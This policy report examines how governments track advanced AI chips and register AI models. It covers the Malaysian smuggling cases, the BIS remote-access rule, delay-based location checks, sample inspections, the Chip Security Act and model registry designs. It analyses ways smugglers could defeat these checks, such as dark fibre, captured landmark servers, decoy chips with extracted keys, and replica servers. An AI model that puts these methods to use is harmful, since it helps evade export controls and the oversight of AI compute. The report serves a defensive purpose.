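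The overall scale of diversion is even less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. If each held eight graphics processors, a common configuration, that would be 7,336 chips. The Super Micro prosecution involves servers worth about $2.5 billion, and the transactions that C4ADS traced came to $13.4 million. These figures cover only detected cases, over different periods and in different units, so they can't be added up to estimate the total. A better estimate would start from the makers' sales and subtract the chips that registered owners could show they have.

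### Data centres and Malaysia's disclosure plan

Inspectors could use a registry of data centres to find where to count chips. Each entry would list the building, its operator and its power connection, which officials could check against the chip records. One megawatt powers roughly 1,000 H100s, so a company that claims to run 10,000 in a building with a one-megawatt connection is mistaken or lying. A building that draws 20 megawatts but has only 500 registered chips also needs explaining, though it may house ordinary servers.

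*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a threshold of about one megawatt for a registry of data centres, but recommends relying mainly on chip records because a covert data centre may be hard to find, while the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Several centres with, say, 5,000 chips each could do the work of one large centre, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites too.

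Malaysia already has some information about its data centres. Its projects had approval for 12.3 gigawatts of electricity supply by August 2026, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). Of 117 approved projects, 55 had started operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). But the ministry lacks information about the chips. Johari, the trade minister, said some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them.

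Malaysia's government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times. The planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of graphics processors they import, but the newspaper reports that they would have to declare only processors subject to US export controls. This limit reduces paperwork and fits the immediate purpose of stopping companies from using Malaysia to evade US rules. However, the record could not show how much AI computing power the country has, because an operator could fill a data centre with Chinese-made chips without declaring any of them.

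A bigger weakness is that the plan, as Johari has described it, concerns the number of chips. *The Vanguard USA* cites an objection from Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* that the minister did not say whether operators would disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without these checks, a company could import 1,000 new chips, send them on to China and show a visitor 1,000 old ones. Electricity data would be a poor substitute, because different chips draw different amounts of power and the same chip draws less when idle. Operators also reserve capacity they don't use. Johari gave the example of a centre that books 100 megawatts and uses 50, and said the government would charge for the unused half.

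The Straits Times reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, so that officials could create records in a public registry and monitor whether the equipment later left the country. Washington is well placed to help with future imports because, since November, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt, but exporters must file monthly reports on them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The list would be less complete for past imports because Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, and its records may list the intermediary instead of the company that brought the server into Malaysia.

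A public registry may also deter operators from cooperating. Royce Tan of MBSB Research recommended a confidential reporting system, so that officials could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information. Malaysia has good reason not to alarm operators, as data centres made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

### Who uses the chips

A custody record can correctly list a chip's owner and location without showing who uses it, which may be a company on another continent. Since October 2023, US rules have barred exporters from supplying advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even at sites outside China. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS, the US export-control agency, had advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the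 provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore apparently rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) now restricts this. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, while the agency takes comments until 19 January 2027. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

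TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A data centre therefore crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP when it provides its 758th H100. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would be enough, or 223 of the newer B300s.

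The threshold also applies across "linked data centres", so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. If three linked sites each provide 300 H100s to Chinese customers, the rule applies because together they provide 900, or 14.2 million TPP. A customer can still spread its work over unconnected providers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five separate data centres would have 3,500 chips, yet no centre would reach the threshold if it served no other such customers.

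An older control might still apply in that case. BIS now says its 2023 rule always covered a data centre if a Chinese company is its only remote user or uses more than half of its computing power. It has told companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill in Congress on remote access, apparently believing it needed new powers to regulate such access. A court may have to decide how far the agency's authority over a chip extends once someone else owns it.

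The rule's most important requirement for record-keeping is that chip sellers know their customers' customers. A seller must obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight reads the rule as also covering cases where a customer outside China trains models for a Chinese company.

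The duty also continues after the sale. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even years later. Centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days to get one. A record of use therefore has to be updated whenever a centre's customers change.

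Sellers must keep the customer checks and be able to produce them, but BIS does not gather them in one place, so they do not form a registry. To find out how much computing power one Chinese company rents across Southeast Asia, an official would have to collect files from every seller and add up the figures. The rule also does not apply to computing rented from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

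### Where to set the threshold

Regulators have used very different thresholds for how much computing power needs attention. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold for reporting large clusters, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued that month and BIS never enforced, set a different threshold for purchases without a licence. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that drew exporters' attention to large data centres. The H100 conversions below are approximate, except the last.

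| Threshold | What it measures | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations per second (2023 executive order) | One cluster | 50,000 |
| 10 megawatts (BIS guidance, 2025) | One data centre | 10,000 |
| 26.9 million TPP (AI Diffusion Rule) | One customer's purchases in a year | 1,700 |
| 1 megawatt (proposed data-centre registry) | One data centre | 1,000 |
| 12 million TPP (November 2026 rule) | Computing provided to companies from China and other covered countries | 758 |

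A data centre could therefore be too small for the proposed registry but still large enough to need a US licence. The 240 chips missing from the worked example would total about a third of the 12 million TPP if they were H100s, and more than 12 million if they were B300s.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As chips get faster, operators need fewer of them to reach it, so the rule covers smaller and smaller operators. As training methods get more efficient, developers need less computing to build a given model, so the rule misses more of the models it was meant to cover. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If better methods cut the computing needed for an equivalent model to a quarter, the same chips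 could train it in a little over three months.

The largest developers' use of computing is outgrowing any fixed threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate that would multiply it by 64 in three years. Thresholds therefore need scheduled reviews. A registry can avoid much of the problem by recording every advanced chip at manufacture, whoever buys it, and applying thresholds only to later duties such as inspections. If officials then lowered a threshold, they would already know which chips it affected.

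### Old chips, other supply chains and the cost of reporting

A registry that opened in 2027 would have no entries for the chips that makers had already sold. It would have to start by asking each owner to declare its chips, and then compare the declarations with the makers' past shipments. The declared chips would be the opening stock in the balance equation. Gigabyte's ability to trace servers a year after it sold them suggests that good records exist for some of these sales. Honest companies would mostly declare their chips if they could not otherwise resell them or get them repaired. Smugglers would not declare theirs, and the registry could at best list the unclaimed chips. That list would be long at first but would matter less as the chips aged.

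Chips from outside the US supply chain are a more lasting problem. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign plants, but it cannot make plants in China report their output to Washington. How much this matters depends on what the registry is for. Enforcing US export controls requires tracking only American chips, but a treaty limiting each country's total computing power would also require China to keep records of its own chips and let others check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which a few firms control advanced manufacturing is ending. It cites an estimate that new monitoring hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Custody records need no new hardware, which is a good reason to start with them.

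The cost of reporting should be modest for large companies. The cloud company in the worked example would report 15,500 chips received, sold or written off in a year, but these would arrive and leave in bulk, and its warehouse software probably lists serial numbers already. Customer checks are more expensive, because someone has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and check again when ownership changes. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden for companies throughout the supply chain. The burden would be heaviest for small firms, which is an argument for exempting small holdings, although a smuggler could then divide a large order among many small firms. The government's costs may be harder to meet. Convergence Analysis concluded in 2024 that the president could order BIS to set up a chip registry immediately, but that the agency was severely underfunded and would probably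 need Congress to approve money to run it.

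## How entries about chips are checked

BIS has too little money to count every exported chip by hand, so a chip registry would need cheaper ways to find false entries. One way is to measure how long a chip takes to return a signed reply, which shows the farthest away it could be. Inspectors can also check a random sample, and analysts can compare entries with customs and electricity records. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, may soon require checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

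### Timing a chip's reply

A fast reply shows that a chip is close, because no signal travels faster than light. The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its factory key and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark multiplies the signal speed by the round-trip time and halves the result. The chip cannot be farther away than that.

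Light covers 300 km in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 km through optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Suppose a registry lists a chip in Johor, and a landmark just across the strait in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within about 500 km of the landmark. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, some 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. But that range also includes Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra, so the result doesn't show which country the chip is in, let alone which building.

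Most errors make the chip look farther away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues point to indirect routes and network congestion as causes, and the chip also needs time to sign its reply. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in Shanghai or that the data centre has a bad connection, so it justifies little more than a closer look. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses delay only to reject false claims about location. It treats this as easier than finding an unknown position, which an uncooperative target can evade.

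The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision of delay methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, against 3 to 100 metres for GPS. But GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Delay methods can be much more precise if the landmark is very close to the chip, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Checks near a border need that precision. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under two milliseconds to rule China out, and every unexplained tenth of a millisecond adds 10 km to the chip's possible distance from the landmark.

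Analysts can draw smaller circles by assuming typical internet speeds, which are well below the limit for fibre. However, a smuggler could then make a distant chip look close by using dark fibre, a private cable that carries signals faster than the public internet because it avoids the usual congestion and detours. Calculating with the full speed of light in fibre removes most of that advantage but makes the circles larger. Two other attacks work whichever speed is assumed. Someone who controls a landmark can report any delay they choose, and someone who has extracted a chip's key can leave a decoy in the approved building to answer in the chip's place.

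*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a defence against decoys. Its program makes the parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so it can identify the chip, and a new starting number each time prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. Across 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the program matched a single run to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs 100% of the time. With so few chips, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure extends down to 98.5%.

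The experiment tested the chips' identity but not their distance, and each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the variation could mask the delay from an extra 2,900 km of fibre, which would let a smuggler move a chip farther than the distance from Singapore to Hainan undetected. Tee and Happel still need to show that fingerprints stay stable when a chip heats up or moves, and that nobody can simulate them.

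Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary version of the basic method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million, and a network of landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They think the method could be working in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. Reuters reported in December 2025, in an article carried by The Standard, that Nvidia's own version would time replies to servers that the company runs. A regulator that relied on this version would have to trust Nvidia's landmarks as well as its keys.

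Timing can verify a chip's location only once the chip is installed and connected, whereas smugglers usually divert chips in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), and every chip they use there could pass the location check.

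### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors who want certainty have to count every chip, but if they accept a small risk of missing a problem, a few hundred checks may be enough. They need a complete list of serial numbers, preferably from the sellers, and a random draw that the owner cannot predict. The owner then has to produce each chip drawn. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors make *n* draws, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about:

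1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing, a single draw fails to find a gap with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* draws fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of the chips missing, 300 draws all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding the shortfall. They need many more draws to have the same chance of finding a smaller shortfall.

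| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Three hundred checks work about as well on a fleet of 500,000 chips as on one of 10,000. The cloud company in the earlier balance calculation could not account for 240 of its 48,500 chips, and 300 checks there would have about a 77% chance of finding a gap.

Registered chips can also be missing because an honest owner replaced them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If a registry were a year behind on replacements at that rate, a check of 300 chips would find at least one wrong serial number about 74% of the time, even with no smuggling. One missing chip is therefore a reason to ask for the repair record, though ten would be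 much harder to explain.

The formula assumes that every chip on the list has the same chance of selection, but in practice this is often untrue. Inspectors who pick chips from the racks instead of the list can't select a missing one. An owner who chooses which hall to open can keep inspectors away from the missing chips' locations, and one who gets a week's notice can borrow chips from another site. The draws may also not be independent. If smugglers took whole eight-chip servers, checking every chip in 38 servers would give 304 results but only 38 independent draws. The chance of finding a 1% shortfall would then be about 32%, compared with 95% for 304 independent draws.

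Fakes also weaken the result. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. If a replica fools an inspector half the time, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of detecting a 1% shortfall. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the company representatives' credentials on arrival with those the company submitted beforehand, look for tampered stickers and test that the equipment works. For stronger confirmation, they suggest getting a signed reply from a powered-on chip.

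BIS would also need a better list to draw from. Its licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, and its general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are companies with advance approval to receive chips.

Travel makes in-person inspections expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald describe two substitutes. In the first, an auditor directs the owner's staff through the building by live video, giving unpredictable instructions to make a deepfake harder. In the second, BIS draws serial numbers from a central registry and gives owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They rate the second method highly, but a smuggler could fly a few chips from southern China to Kuala Lumpur within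 48 hours and ship them from there, so BIS would have to request enough chips at once to make that impractical. Sending 300 chips to an embassy would burden everyone involved, while a sample of 30 would reliably reveal only a shortfall of around 10% or more.

### Electricity and customs records

Electricity data is attractive because power meter readings are hard to falsify. To turn a reading into a number of chips, an analyst subtracts the power used by cooling and other equipment, then divides the rest by the average power per chip. The meter supplies only the total, so the analyst has to get the other two figures elsewhere. If an H100 running at full power uses roughly one kilowatt, a reading of 48.5 megawatts is consistent with 48,500 chips at full power, 97,000 at half power, or none in a building full of ordinary servers. Removing 240 of 48,500 chips would cut the load by about half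 a per cent, but a small dip in use could easily do the same. Electricity data can still expose a large mismatch between a building's load and its registered chips.

Customs and shipping records are better suited to following individual consignments. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and compares the licence, export declaration, carrier's tracking data and warehouse receipt to see whether the quantity or recipient changes along the way. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as the least effective check on location, because people forge documents and the chips soon pass through a large network of small resellers. They consider it most useful for confirming that US companies are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

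Comparing documents may not reveal smuggled chips. A smuggling ring that federal investigators in Texas broke up in 2025 allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, and its papers could still have matched perfectly. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see American export filings, but the public cannot, so Malaysia would need the US government's help to compare them with its own import records.

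These records are more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for reaching a verdict. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar order for the direct checks, starting with continuous timing checks, then periodic video inspections, then site visits for risky exports or when something looks wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, backed a matching bill in the House. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. A redraft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended this to one year and let companies comply in any of these ways:

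- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certification by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that it can account for all its chips, if the department accepts that it keeps them under continuous and secure control
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the department decides can verify location "with significant confidence"

A timed reply is stronger evidence than a certification, because it depends on physics and a key rather than on a company's statement about its own chips. The redraft also requires chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms instead of "outfitted with" them, so an exporter could comply through audits without altering the chip.

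Licence holders would have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with, including attempts to fake its location. The department would have one year to study improvements and report to Congress, and could require the improvements within two years of finishing the study. It would then review new methods every year for three years, starting no later than two years after enactment.

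The redraft would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a registry of every covered chip, with its location and current end user. The department could require licence holders to supply this information.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031, to write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That leaves little for government inspectors abroad, so exporters or private auditors would probably do most of the checking. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

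By November 2026 the Senate had put the bill into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to include it in the final package. Her sources said the bill had changed little. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text of the package and Congress had not passed it, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

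### The case for the Act and the objections

Supporters first point to the scale of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia has said that the diversion authorities and the media have uncovered is insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Both claims could be true, since the estimate also tries to count undetected smuggling.

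The Action Fund also argues that location checks would allow more exports. Without them, it says, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous licensing, which helps smugglers. This argument depends on BIS relaxing its rules once the checks are working. The July 2025 redraft allows for that by asking the department to recommend more flexible controls for chips with approved mechanisms, but it does not guarantee any.

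Industry groups doubted that the technology was ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The objection is harder to sustain now that Nvidia has decided to require some foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence. The redraft also offers the option of site audits, which address the objection more directly because they don't require new technology.

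Determined smugglers might still fake a location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that anyone supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is convincing for attacks that cost money per chip, such as extracting keys. It is weaker for attacks that use dark fibre or a captured landmark server, because one cable or server could fake the location of every chip in a building.

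The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to the bill as first introduced because an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might use it to locate or disable sensitive government and military chips. The center compared this risk with the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. A researcher found a serious flaw in that access within a year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The center also objected that the bill ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, which could lead to a compulsory kill switch.

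The comparison with the Clipper chip fits a kill switch better than a delay check. The Clipper chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, whereas a delay check reveals an approximate distance and does not access the data on the chip. The July 2025 redraft also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism or location hardware on the chip. However, any new firmware can contain mistakes, and a database of chip locations would be worth stealing. Audits avoid the firmware risk, but their location records could still be stolen.

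The trade objection is harder to settle. Foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to American servers and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer noted in September 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale, which limits how many customers could switch, though more could do so as Chinese chips improve.

### China's questions about backdoors

China has expressed this distrust most openly. After the calls in Washington for location checks, China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, hidden features that would let the United States bypass their security. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location verification without making its products less secure.

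A delay check uses the attestation key already in the chip and needs no backdoor or kill switch. The owner can refuse to let the chip respond. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the method as a way for owners to prove a claim about location, and says it would not allow invasive monitoring without their cooperation. Under a legal mandate, however, an owner who refused could lose access to future chips.

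A foreign regulator would find Nvidia's denial hard to confirm. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring agent, but much of how its GPUs work is proprietary. Better design could at least reduce what a chip discloses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a secure device that would time the signals itself and report only that it was in a permitted area. It wouldn't necessarily tell the landmark which device it was. This would help an owner who wanted to keep the device's location private, but a regulator who suspected a backdoor would still have to trust whoever built the device.

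The regulator also has reason to look beyond the current bill, because Foster plans to introduce a stricter one in 2027. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster's next bill would require every advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, so a diverted chip might not run at all.

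## What model registries record

Checks on a chip's location and owner don't show which models anyone trained on it. Officials have to get that information from developers, and a model registry would give developers one place to file it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed design. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote it, had called for a national registry the year before. Existing laws are much narrower, and most of them provide for registering something other than models.

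### The 2024 design, field by field

Under the proposal, a developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if the model met any of these conditions:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the word fragments or other small units that models process.
- The model uses at least 10¹² parameters (weights) at a time while running.
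- Training used at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make work in that field easier.

McKernon and colleagues chose figures that would exclude every model released before January 2024 but include the next generation. They do not say which fields an outsider could check, so the last column below is inferred from what each field contains.

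| Field | What the developer would file | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, company or tax number, address, contacts | Yes, in a company register |
| Openness | Licence, and whether weights, data and code are public | Yes, by trying to download them |
| Size | Total parameters (to within 10%) and average number active | Only with the weights |
| Training compute | Operations, including fine-tuning (to within 10%) | Partly, by estimating from other fields |
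| Data | Number of tokens (to within 5%) and types, such as text or video | No |
| Architecture | General design, number and types of layers | Only with the weights |
| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters, and the name of any cloud provider | Partly, through the provider or a chip registry |
| Security | How the developer protects weights, data and code | Only by inspection |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the developer's own tests | Partly, by repeating them on the released model |
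| Monitoring | What the developer watches for after release, and how it responds | No |

If a developer keeps its weights private, an outsider can fully confirm only the first two fields. An official could check some of the other fields against each other. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the active parameters multiplied by the tokens. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens should therefore have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and a developer that reported 8 × 10²⁴ would need to explain the difference. But a developer that understated both compute and tokens by the same proportion would pass this check, and the rule leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning.

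Chip records offer a more independent check. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If a developer claims to have done this in three months, either the claim is wrong or the developer used faster, less precise arithmetic. To check, an official would need the dates of the training run, which the proposal does not ask for, and a count of the chips from someone other than the developer. The cloud provider's name is useful because the official could ask the provider for that count. The proposal leaves out data centre locations because a list of them would help saboteurs.

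The registry would record little about provenance under this design. The summary lists training data provenance among the registry's contents, but the detailed recommendations would not at first require developers to disclose where the data came from or whether it was under copyright. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to resist disclosure, because datasets are a competitive advantage and naming the sources can invite lawsuits. The design also has no field for a parent model, so a company that built on another developer's weights would not have to name the original model.

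Officials may be unable to tell whether a developer's description of a model's architecture is accurate, which McKernon and colleagues concede could encourage developers to keep it vague. For security, they recommend that governments adopt a standard framework for grading developers' protections. They would require developers to share the results of evaluations they had already run, but would not prescribe any, because the science of evaluation was immature.

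If developers register models before release rather than before training, officials get more accurate figures and developers don't have to register models they never release. However, a model that a company uses only internally would never appear in the registry. McKernon and colleagues accept that such a model could still do harm, for instance if someone stole its weights or its developer lost control of it during testing.

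After registration, developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. They could group similar models into a family and file full details only for the most capable version. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the best earlier one by 20% in size, training compute or data, or by a similar margin in a test of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. A version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family. Any rule that applied to one member of a family would apply to all, to discourage developers from putting all their models in one family.

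The 20% rule has two weaknesses. If each version counts as the new baseline, four successive increases of 19% would double a model's size without a full entry. The permitted errors would also let a developer report the first version's size 10% too high and the next one's 10% too low, so that real growth of 46% looked like less than 20%. Comparing each version with the last full entry would fix the first weakness, and tighter error margins would reduce the second.

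### What existing laws register

Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to creating a model registry. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or after they learn that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk without revealing trade secrets.

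The same Act creates a database of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as education and law enforcement. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. One model might be used in hundreds of the listed products or in none. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

China registers algorithms and services. Under its *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, announced in 2021 and since extended to generative AI, a company must file if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of the model's size. According to McKernon and colleagues, the registry's main purpose is to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption.

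California and New York both regulate developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place extra duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California has no register. Developers publish a transparency report for each new model on their own websites, and large developers also publish a safety framework. New York requires identical documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the basic report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but need not give its size, training compute or data.

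New York also registers the large developers themselves. The state opened its portal on 10 November 2026 and gave companies until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Each company must file its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts with DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT will publish the list of companies but not their contact details, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

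| Law | What it registers | Trigger | What the company files | Who can read it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Models | 10²⁵ operations | A notice with supporting evidence | The Commission, with a public list of models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU database | Products | Use in a high-risk field | Contact details and a description | Mostly the public | As above |
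| China | Algorithms and services | Power to sway opinion or mobilise people | Provider's name, field of use, self-assessment | The regulator, with a public summary | 100,000 yuan, and suspension of updates |
| California | Nothing, but requires public documents | 10²⁶ operations | Report on each model, plus a safety framework from large developers | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
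| New York register | Companies | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | DIGIT, with a public list of companies | $1,000 a day |

A New York developer must renew its filing whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, but the Act does not require the filing to name any model. DIGIT might be able to require model names without new legislation, because the Act lets it decide what other information the form must contain. Until it does, anyone who wants a list of models will have to compile one from the developers' websites.

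New York has separate penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of its document rules and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act requires smaller frontier developers to publish the basic report and report safety incidents too, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a similar national list. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it after releasing a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. The bill entered the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925 and went to two committees, where it was still pending in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

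The bill would register companies and collect almost the same information as New York's form. Developers would have to renew their filings every year instead of every two, and the daily fine would be $10,000. Unlike New York's test for a large developer, the bill's test covers companies that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the spending test as a way to learn about secretive laboratories such as Safe Superintelligence. But a company has to meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would not have to register.

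For individual models, the bill would again rely on reports on developers' websites, but these would have to be machine-readable, which would make a list easier to compile. Developers would also have to send the government an unredacted copy of any report they redacted, whereas in New York they only have to keep the redacted information for five years. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, but nobody would have to check parameter counts or training compute figures.

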